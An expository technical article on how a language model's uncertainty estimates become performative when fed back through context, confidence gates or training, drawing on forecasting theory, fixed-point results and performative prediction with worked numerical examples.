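# Do Feedback Loops Distort a Model's Uncertainty Estimates When the Model Conditions on Them?

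## How a model's uncertainty estimate gets back into the model

A large language model is a program that reads text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. The models make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, so researchers have developed ways to attach an uncertainty estimate to a model's output. An uncertainty estimate is any number or phrase that indicates how likely an answer or an action is to be right. It can be a statement at the end of a reply, such as "I'm 80% sure", or a figure that software computes from the model's internal probabilities and that no user sees.

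For a long time, uncertainty estimates were mostly used to grade finished answers. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) surveys a shift towards systems that use the estimate while the model is still working, and that retry, search, ask or stop when confidence is low. This creates a loop. If a confidence of 60% triggers a second attempt, it changes the chance that the delivered answer is right, whereas a rain forecast has no effect on the rain. A forecast is performative when announcing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. A model's uncertainty estimate can become performative as soon as the model, or the software around it, acts on it.

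### Where the estimates come from

The cheapest signal is already inside the model. At each position it has a probability for every token, and token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), summed over all tokens t.

Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens have any probability worth counting: Canberra with 0.7, Sydney with 0.2 and Melbourne with 0.1. The entropy is then about 1.16 bits. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.58 bits, and a split of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.16. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer yields one figure for the whole answer. (Many papers use natural logarithms, in which case the unit is the nat and the first figure becomes 0.80.)

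Entropy measures uncertainty about the model's next token, so it can be low even when the outcome in the world is uncertain. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of at least 0.998, although a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5. Entropy can also be high when the model is certain of the fact, because the model may split probability between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

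Sampling avoids the wording problem. The user asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree, ideally after grouping those that mean the same thing. Each sample requires an extra run, and the method fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions and drew three more answers to each. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the original.

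Verbalized confidence is an estimate that the model writes out as text, for example "80%". Because it needs only a prompt, it is the usual choice for commercial models whose internals users can't access. But the number depends on how the request for confidence is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request and held the answers fixed, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

Finally, researchers can train probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an output. A probe adds almost no computation at run time, but it requires access to the activations and labelled examples for training. Probes can also run very early. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, built probes for programming tasks, including one that uses the model's state before the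 model has written any code.

### Three routes back

An uncertainty estimate gets back into the model most directly through the text. A model computes each new token from everything before it, including its own words, so a line reading "confidence: 40%" becomes input for the tokens that follow. A confidence estimate written after the final answer cannot affect that answer, but it can affect the next turn. A developer can also compute the number from entropy and insert it into the text, or an experimenter can make one up. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares two designs for agents, which are models that work in steps and use tools. Both designs ask for confidence in the same words, but one discards the number before the next step, while the other, following *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), keeps it in the agent's memory.

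On the second route, the model may never receive the number. Software compares it with a threshold and, on one side of the threshold, triggers a retry, a search, a question to the user, or an abstention. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) does this for individual tokens. It sets the threshold near the 95th percentile of token entropy from an ordinary run, so only about one token in twenty gets extra computation. Matsnev's own agent applies the idea to whole requests. It rates how incompletely the user has specified the task, and above a threshold it asks for clarification instead of acting.

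Gates like these can work without a trustworthy probability. *CoRefine* (2026) treats token confidence as a poor estimator of correctness but still uses its drops and trends to decide when to keep refining an answer. However, the response a gate triggers must help in the cases the gate selects, and in experiments by Rakasi and colleagues it usually did not. They used a probe's uncertainty to trigger regeneration of code, up to five attempts, in three small models on two benchmarks. Accuracy fell in five of the six set-ups, by 3 to 10 percentage points, because the retries tended to replace correct first drafts with incorrect random samples. Regenerating until the code passed its tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. That comparison is biased towards the tests, since passing them also counts as being correct, but the losses from the uncertainty gate don't depend on it.

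Even a better probe would not be enough to decide whether the system should intervene. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) adopt a quantity from earlier work called the intervention advantage, which is the expected utility of intervening at this point minus the expected utility of carrying on. It can differ greatly between two situations with the same risk of failure, because some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, are harder to undo than others, such as opening the wrong file.

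The third route goes through training, where the estimate becomes a reward or a filter on the training data and changes the model's weights. This affects every later answer and estimate, whereas a line in the context or a gate affects only one run. Two different kinds of reward are both called training on confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, whether or not the answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives that rewards of this type make the model more confident than it was before. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they can help only if confidence already correlates with correctness on the problems at hand. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead compares each stated confidence c with the outcome Y, which is 1 for success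 and 0 for failure, and gives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)². The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success.

### Scoring an estimate on ten answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers with these confidences.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right |
| 2 | 0.9 | right |
| 3 | 0.9 | right |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.6 | right |
| 6 | 0.6 | right |
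| 7 | 0.6 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.3 | right |
| 10 | 0.3 | wrong |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. Three of the four answers at 0.9 are right, or 75%, a gap of 0.15. Half are right at both 0.6 and 0.3, which gives gaps of 0.10 and 0.20. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which here is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. Confidences in real data rarely fall into neat groups, so the analyst has to divide the scale into bins. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

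The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so it needs no bins. Lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong answer at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The ten contributions add up to 2.46, so the score is 0.246.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidences. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 8/2)/24 = 0.625, compared with an average of 0.5 for random confidences.

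Replacing all ten confidences with 0.60, the overall share of right answers, reduces ECE to zero and slightly improves the Brier score, to 0.24. AUROC falls to 0.5 because a constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Two of the three measures therefore improve, even though the new estimate is useless for picking out answers to check.

The same split between calibration and ranking appears in practice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models rate proposed solutions to 100 software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% succeeded, and its ECE was 0.42. A simple statistical rescaling reduced ECE to 0.01 but didn't change the order of the estimates, whose AUROC was a weak 0.58. The order is often what matters for a gate. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with good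 overall calibration are often poor at distinguishing right from wrong attempts at a single question. However, verbalized confidence ranked answers well on the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. Those figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors.

### The response curve, and what the estimate is about

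All of these measures assume that the estimate doesn't affect the outcome. Once the estimate feeds back into the model, we also need to know how the outcome depends on it. The response curve a(c) is the chance that the final answer is right when the model has been shown confidence c. The estimate is self-fulfilling if a(c) rises with c, because higher confidence makes a right answer more likely, and self-defeating if a(c) falls. A value where a(c) = c is a fixed point, meaning the estimate remains accurate after the system has acted on it.

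A response curve is easy to confuse with a calibration plot, which sorts answers by the confidence the model produced. Easy questions tend to come with high confidence, so a calibration plot can slope upwards even if the number has no influence on anything, in which case the response curve would be flat. To measure the response curve, an experimenter has to set c independently of the question's difficulty, for instance by showing different numbers for the same question. The curve is also specific to a model, task and route, and there is no reason to expect one gate's curve to apply to another.

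Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and it gives each one a confidence estimate of 0.60. Any estimate below 0.70 triggers a double-check. Out of every 100 answers, the double-check corrects 20 of the 40 wrong ones and makes 5 of the 60 right ones wrong, leaving 75 right. The 0.60 estimate was exactly right for the first answers but 15 points too low for the final ones. The model's self-assessment didn't change in between, so we can't judge whether the estimate was good without specifying which answer it refers to.

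If all the questions are alike, a(c) on this gate is 0.75 below the threshold and 0.60 above it, so the estimate counts as self-defeating even though the user is plainly better off. Measured against the final answers, ECE rises from 0 to 0.15, but the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.21 because answers that are right 75% of the time are easier to predict than answers that are right 60% of the time. An evaluation that reported only the Brier score would not show that the estimate had stopped matching the success rate.

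When an agent works in steps, its confidence might concern the current step or the whole task. Hathidara trains for the latter because several different actions may be acceptable at any one point. Calibrated estimates for each step do not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the task. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same coin flip. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, an estimate of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, yet the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, add that an analyst must state which parts of the process (the prompt, the sampling of the answer, its interpretation) stay fixed and which vary.

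In a single-question test, evaluators can save the first answer and score it later, but once an agent has changed course, they have no record of what would have happened otherwise. Runs stopped early because of the estimate also never reach the later points where it could be checked, so the remaining data are a selected sample. Lin and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to switch off the control policy or correct for this selection.

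### Three things that go by the name of distortion

In the double-check example, the estimate changed the outcome. Such a change can be good or bad. The double-check raised 60% to 75%, whereas the retries in Rakasi and colleagues' work made the code worse. The gap between the estimate and the final result can grow in either case. Evidence that the estimate changed the outcome comes from a difference in success on the same tasks between runs with and without the estimate.

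An estimate can also influence the next one. A model that reads "80%" in its own earlier text might write something close to 80% again, regardless of what has happened since. Drifting confidence is not enough to show this effect, because confidence can drift without a feedback loop. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.5's average success estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. It fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. The model based these estimates on the task and the partial work, not on earlier estimates.

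An uncertainty estimate can also lose its ability to rank outcomes. Hathidara trained an agent to state calibrated confidence, then measured its token entropy, which the confidence reward did not use. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three test environments. Training cut entropy roughly sixfold, and in two of the environments entropy then ranked outcomes worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.399 and 0.430. In those two, the model now tended to be more certain of its tokens on steps from failing runs than on steps from successful ones. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor in all three environments.

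AUROC can also fall because a gate worked. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.3 and are right 30% of the time. AUROC is 0.81. If the gate triggers a retry that raises the second half's accuracy to 90%, the original confidence no longer separates right final answers from wrong ones. AUROC is then exactly 0.5 against the final answers, though it is still 0.81 against the first answers.

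## When a forecast that changes its outcome can still be right

In the double-check example, a report of 0.60 was correct for the model's first answers but 15 points too low for the final ones. Reporting 0.75 would also have been wrong, because the check doesn't run at 0.75 and the model is then right only 60% of the time. Is there any number the model could report that would still be correct after the system acted on it?

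In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because making a prediction public can make it false, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on until Dover, and so on without end.

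### If the response is continuous, a correct forecast exists

Two early papers argued that a public forecast can be correct even when it changes the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect and therefore on any forecast they believe. Simon (1954), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, studied polls that influence votes. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up the argument in the equation p = R(P), where P is the announced forecast and p is the resulting value. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which makes P a fixed point of R. For a model's confidence, P is the reported confidence c and R is the response curve a(c), so the reported confidence is correct when a(c) = c.

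The proof for a single number is short. Assume that a is continuous, so that a tiny change in the report never makes accuracy jump. Let g(c) = a(c) − c, which is how far accuracy exceeds the report. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, so

g(0) = a(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = a(1) − 1 ≤ 0.

By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point a(c) = c, so the report is correct.

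The argument also works for self-defeating forecasts. Suppose the software runs the double-check at random with probability 1 − c, so that a report of 0.60 triggers it 40% of the time. Checking raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75, so overall accuracy is a(c) = 0.60 + 0.15(1 − c) = 0.75 − 0.15c. This equals c when c = 0.75/1.15, or about 0.652. If the model reports 0.652, the check runs on about 35% of answers and 65.2% of the final answers are right. This is the only such value because accuracy falls as the report rises. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, concluded more generally that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version.

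Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from the n-dimensional cube [0,1]ⁿ into itself. A single forecast doesn't need a theorem this general, but several interacting forecasts do. Suppose an agent reports confidences c₁ and c₂ for two steps and shifts its checking effort towards the step with the lower confidence, so that the accuracies are 0.7 + 0.2(c₂ − c₁) and 0.6 + 0.2(c₁ − c₂). Correcting c₁ changes the accuracy of the second step, so applying the one-dimensional argument to each step separately isn't enough. The theorem guarantees that some pair of confidences equals both accuracies at once, and here that pair is about 0.686 and 0.614.

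These theorems establish that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that this requires knowing the whole of R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. The randomized double-check has the same problem. If the model ignores half of the instructions to check its work, the gain from checking is halved and the correct report moves from 0.652 to about 0.628, so an engineer who assumed full compliance would publish the wrong number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

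### A threshold can leave no correct report

The original double-check ran only when the report was below 0.70, which makes the response curve jump.

| Reported confidence | Does the check run? | Final accuracy | Accuracy minus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.69 | yes | 0.75 | +0.06 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | no | 0.60 | −0.15 |

No single report is correct. If the report is below the 0.70 threshold, accuracy is always 0.75, so the report is too low. If the report is 0.70 or higher, accuracy is always 0.60, so the report is too high.

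Whether a correct report exists depends on where the engineer sets the threshold. The model could correctly report 0.60 and go unchecked if the threshold were 0.55, or correctly report 0.75 and trigger the check if it were 0.80. No correct report exists only when the threshold is above 0.60 and no higher than 0.75. The direction of the change in accuracy at the threshold also matters, because a curve that starts above the line a(c) = c can get below it only by crossing the line, which gives a correct report, or by jumping down over it. A gate that improves low-confidence answers produces a downward jump, so a useful gate can leave the model with no correct report. A gate that makes those answers worse, as the retries in the experiments of Rakasi and colleagues usually did, produces an upward jump, so the curve still has to cross the line.

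Thresholds like this are also common outside AI. In Perdomo's example, school counselors give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success is below a cutoff.

Language models write numbers as digits, usually in whole percentages, so there may be no exact fixed point among the forecasts they can report. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Fixed points and free will* similarly argues that computer programs work on strings of digits, and that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to the space of such strings. The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Unless a report of 100% is exactly right, there are two neighbouring percentages such that accuracy is at or above the lower one when the model reports it, and below the higher one when the model reports that. The two errors add up to the spacing of the scale plus the drop in accuracy between the two reports. For the randomized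 check, the neighbours are 0.65 and 0.66 and the errors add up to 0.0115, which hardly matters. For the threshold, they are 0.69 and 0.70 and the errors add up to 0.16, nearly all of which comes from the jump.

### Oakes, Dawid and the randomizing forecaster

Statisticians met the same obstacle in the 1980s while studying weather forecasts. In 1982 Philip Dawid had shown that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities all follow from a single consistent probability distribution, must expect to be calibrated in the long run. Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that some such forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in a single page. Take any forecasting system, and suppose that whenever it forecasts rain with probability x, the true chance of rain is f(x), where

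f(x) = x + ½ if x ≤ ½, and f(x) = 1 − x if x > ½.

No x satisfies f(x) = x. It rains on 80% of days with a forecast of 30% and on 30% of days with a forecast of 70%, so the frequencies never match the forecasts, however long the record gets.

Dawid's construction, published as a comment on Oakes's paper, is even simpler. It rains if the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes this as the standard counterexample. Real weather doesn't behave like this, but Oakes and Dawid only needed one possible world in which the forecaster fails. A confidence gate, however, does respond to the forecast, and the 0.70 threshold is a milder version of Dawid's construction.

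*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of events. Any forecasting method that doesn't randomize will be miscalibrated on some sequence, but a forecaster who randomizes can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close to each other. In an example from *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021), the forecaster randomizes by announcing a 70% chance of rain with probability 1/3 and a 50% chance with probability 2/3.

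This result holds only if the weather can't respond to the number the forecaster draws, though it may depend on the probabilities of drawing each number. Foster and Hart point out that if the weather could respond to the number drawn, Dawid's rule would defeat the randomizing forecaster too. A gate does respond to that number, and a model with its stated confidence in its context can, so Foster and Vohra's guarantee doesn't carry over to either.

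Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can meet a weaker standard, continuous calibration, without randomizing, even if the outcome responds to the forecast. Ordinary calibration counts days with a forecast of 69.9% separately from days with a forecast of 70%. Continuous calibration combines nearby forecasts, giving less weight to those further away, before comparing them with the frequency of rain.

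The method of Vovk and colleagues shows why such a forecaster can succeed. Before each forecast, a sceptic who bets against the forecaster announces a stake S(c) for every possible forecast c. The sceptic then wins S(c)(Y − c), where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The only restriction is that S(c) must be continuous. The forecaster looks for a value of c at which the stake is zero, so that the sceptic wins nothing whatever happens. If there is no such value, the intermediate value theorem implies that the stake is either positive everywhere or negative everywhere. If it is positive, the forecaster announces 1, and the sceptic can't gain because Y − 1 is never positive. If it is negative, the forecaster announces 0, and the sceptic can't gain because Y is never negative. This time only the sceptic's stakes need to be continuous, so the response curve can jump anywhere.

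When a forecaster of this kind faces Dawid's rule, the forecasts converge on 0.50, sometimes falling just below it and sometimes at or just above it. Vovk and colleagues note that an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision can't detect the failure. With the double-check, the forecasts would converge on 0.70, and about two thirds would fall just below it, since ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.70.

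*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes the same behaviour in a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them daily. The probabilities serve as prices in an imaginary market, and the design ensures that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For each day, consider a sentence stating that the reasoner gives that same sentence a probability below 80% on that day. Any probability below 80% makes the sentence true, and any other makes it false, so no probability matches the truth. The paper proves that the reasoner's probability for these sentences converges to 80%. If it stayed clearly below 80%, traders could keep buying sentences that were sure to be true, and if it stayed clearly above, they could keep selling sentences that were sure to be false. Trades in this market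 must depend continuously on prices, so once the probability is close enough to 80%, no trader can exploit which side it falls on. Each sentence is still either true or false, depending on whether its probability is below 80%.

### What Perdomo proved about performative outcomes

The 1954 papers needed a continuous response curve and a forecaster who knew it. Perdomo needs neither. In this setting a question x arrives, the predictor draws a forecast c, and the outcome Y may depend on both in any way, jumps included. The predictor passes a test w if

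|E[w(x, c) · (Y − c)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over questions, forecasts and outcomes, and ε is a small tolerance. Perdomo calls a predictor performatively multicalibrated if it passes every test in a chosen collection.

The strength of this property depends on which tests the collection contains. If the only test is w = 1, the only requirement is that average accuracy match the average report. Perdomo identifies this requirement with the guarantee in the 1954 papers. A test that equals 1 on geometry questions and 0 on all others requires the averages to match on geometry questions. If the collection contained every bounded test, each forecast would have to equal the true chance of the outcome given x and c.

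To build such a predictor, Perdomo starts with a forecasting method like that of Vovk and colleagues. The method makes a forecast, observes the outcome that follows, updates its rule and repeats this n times. The final predictor stores all n rules and picks one at random for each new question. For a finite collection of k tests, each with values between −1 and 1 and continuous in the forecast, the error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

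√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n).

With ten tests and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million.

The requirement that tests be continuous in the forecast is important, as the double-check example demonstrates. Let the model report 0.69 with probability 5/8 and 0.70 with probability 3/8. The average report is

5/8 × 0.69 + 3/8 × 0.70 = 0.69375,

and average accuracy is

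5/8 × 0.75 + 3/8 × 0.60 = 0.69375.

The average report equals the average accuracy, but each report is wrong. Answers reported at 0.69 are right 75% of the time, and answers reported at 0.70 are right only 60% of the time. Changing how often the model gives each report can't fix this, because the accuracy at each value depends only on that value. The test w = 1 gives an error of zero, and the continuous test w = c gives an error of 0.0004. A test that equals 1 for reports below 0.70 and 0 otherwise gives an error of 0.0375. ECE is zero if the two reports share a bin and 0.075 if they don't.

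Perdomo's theorem guarantees that errors cancel out on average across all reports, under any weighting that changes smoothly with the report. It does not guarantee calibration in the everyday sense, where 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. The theorem's guarantee may be enough for someone who treats 0.69 and 0.70 alike, but the gate treats them differently, as would a user who knew where the threshold was.

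Randomizing makes the reports right on average, but it also makes the final answers less accurate, which calibration measures don't detect. If the model always reports 0.69, the check always runs and 75% of final answers are right, so the report is consistently 6 points too low. With the mixture, the check runs only five times in eight, and accuracy falls to about 69%. The Brier score also worsens, from 0.191 to 0.213.

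Perdomo constructs an example in which this loss of accuracy is as large as possible. The chance of the event is c + 0.01 if the forecast c is at most 0.5, and c − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is right. Picking at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is right on average, and the error on any given continuous test shrinks to zero as the two numbers get closer. (The paper's introduction states this for all bounded tests, but the proof covers only continuous ones.) But the event then happens about half the time, and the mean squared error is about 0.25, the same as when forecasting a coin flip and the worst that any forecast can do here. Always forecasting 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time and gives an error of 0.01, as does always forecasting 1, which makes it happen 99% of the time.

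The mixture looks good only on data that its own use has produced. Half the outcomes in those data are 1, so a forecast of 0 would score badly. Perdomo proves a general version of this for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error. A predictor that passes the right collection of tests is performatively stable, meaning that no rival in the comparison group has a lower error on the data the predictor generated. The comparison does not include the different data that a rival would have generated, which might be far more predictable.

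### When several forecasts are correct

A continuous curve has at least one fixed point, but it can have more. Suppose a hypothetical model stops early on a problem when it is given a low confidence estimate and works the problem through when it is given a high one. Its accuracy is 0.40 for any confidence up to 0.50, rises linearly to 0.80 at a confidence of 0.70, and stays there. The graph of accuracy against confidence is roughly S-shaped.

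| Confidence shown | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.80 |

There are three fixed points, at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. If the model always reports the same one, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is 0.24 at 0.40 and 0.60, and 0.16 at 0.80.

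An evaluator who finds that a model reports 0.40 and is right 40% of the time will probably conclude that it is inaccurate but well calibrated. The logs don't show that the same model would be right 80% of the time if it were shown 0.80. Retraining the confidence estimate on those logs wouldn't reveal this either, because 0.40 is already the best constant forecast for that data. Only an experiment that varies the confidence shown to the model would uncover the better fixed point. Whether repeated correction from another starting point would settle at 0.40, at 0.80 or not at all is a separate question.

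Bank runs have a similar structure. Palacio-Vera uses them as the typical case of a group whose members all do what they expect the others to do. If depositors expect a run, they withdraw their money and cause one, and if they expect calm, they leave it in the bank. Either forecast can come true, so a public forecaster in such a group needs to be believed. In the same way, a report of 0.80 is correct for the invented model only because the model responds to it. If the model still behaved as it does at 0.40, the report would be 40 points too high.

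## Whether repeated recalibration settles down

An engineer who finds that a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy can recalibrate it by replacing the old number with the observed accuracy. But if the model acts on its confidence, the new number changes the accuracy again, and the engineer has to repeat the correction. On the S-shaped curve with fixed points at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, a model that reads 0.61 is right 62% of the time. Once it reads 0.62, it is right 64% of the time, and further corrections give 0.68, 0.76 and finally 0.80, where they stop. From 0.59, the corrections go down through 0.58, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.44 to 0.40. The model ends up perfectly calibrated in both cases, but a two-point difference in starting confidence has become a 40-point difference.

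Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of this process in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default. The high rate makes default even more likely, so the bank's estimate is now too low. The bank then retrains its model on recent loans, which changes its rates and, in turn, the next batch of data.

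### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data that appears when that model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. Averaging the loss over the model's own data gives its performative risk:

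PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model only has to beat its rivals on the data that its own use produces. Retraining, or "repeated risk minimization", uses the data from the current model to choose the next one:

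θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

If retraining returns the same model, that model is stable.

For a single confidence c, D(c) is the distribution of right and wrong answers, where an answer is right with probability a(c). If 62% of the answers are right, the constant with the lowest mean squared error is 0.62. Retraining is therefore the same as the engineer's correction, cₜ₊₁ = a(cₜ), and the stable confidences are the fixed points of the response curve. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) studies the broader case in which a prediction influences the outcome but not the input. In that paper, each input x has its own response curve p*(x, ŷ), the probability of the outcome when the prediction is ŷ.

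### The convergence theorem

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two coins that land on "right" with probabilities p and q, it is |p − q|. So for a single confidence, the smallest ε that works is the largest absolute slope of the response curve.

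The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity with constant γ means that the loss curves upwards everywhere, so its gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. Smoothness with constant β means that the gradient changes by at most β for each unit the parameters or the data move. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

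Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give a short proof that compares two starting models, θ and φ. G(θ) is the model obtained by retraining on θ's data.

1. G(φ) minimizes the loss on φ's data, so the average gradient there is zero.
2. The data of θ and φ differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, the average gradient at G(φ) on θ's data is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
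3. G(θ) minimizes the loss on θ's data. By strong convexity, the gradient at G(φ) on those data is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

Combining the last two steps gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If the factor is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that all models converge to a single point.

The squared error (y − c)² has gradient 2(c − y), so γ and β are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1. Thus repeated recalibration is sure to settle if the response curve's slope stays between −1 and 1 and doesn't come arbitrarily close to either.

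The condition can't be weakened in general. In a counterexample by Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts θ, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, and the loss is squared error. With ε = 1, each round of retraining adds 1 to the prediction, so no stable model exists. With ε = 1.5, a stable prediction exists at −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and ever larger numbers. They also show that if the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

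In a particular case, though, retraining may converge well outside the guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a credit-scoring system on 18,357 records, in which applicants adjusted three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. They also tried retraining with only one gradient step per round, which converged when applicants responded weakly, although even the weakest response tested was too strong for the theorem to cover. Corrections also settle for the S-shaped curve, even though its slope is 2 in the middle, because the curve is flat around 0.40 and 0.80.

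### Three response curves

The next table shows repeated recalibration for two linear response curves, both with a fixed point at 0.60. In the last column, the engineer sets each new confidence to the average of the old confidence and the newly observed accuracy.

| Corrections made | a(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c | a(c) = 1.32 − 1.2c | a(c) = 1.32 − 1.2c, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
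| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.672 | 0.6005 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.514 | 0.59995 |
| 4 | 0.6125 | 0.704 | 0.600005 |

On the first curve, the slope of −0.5 means that each correction overshoots the fixed point but halves the distance to it. On the second, a slope of −1.2 makes each overshoot 20% larger than the last, until the line levels off because accuracy can't exceed 1. The twelfth correction brings the confidence to 1.00, where the model is right only 12% of the time. The thirteenth lowers it to 0.12, where the model is always right, and from then on the confidence alternates between these two values. Each of these corrections matches the latest data exactly but is off by 88 points once the model reads it.

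Averaging works because it makes each correction smaller. If the new accuracy has weight w and the curve has slope b, the distance to the fixed point is multiplied in each round by

1 − w(1 − b).

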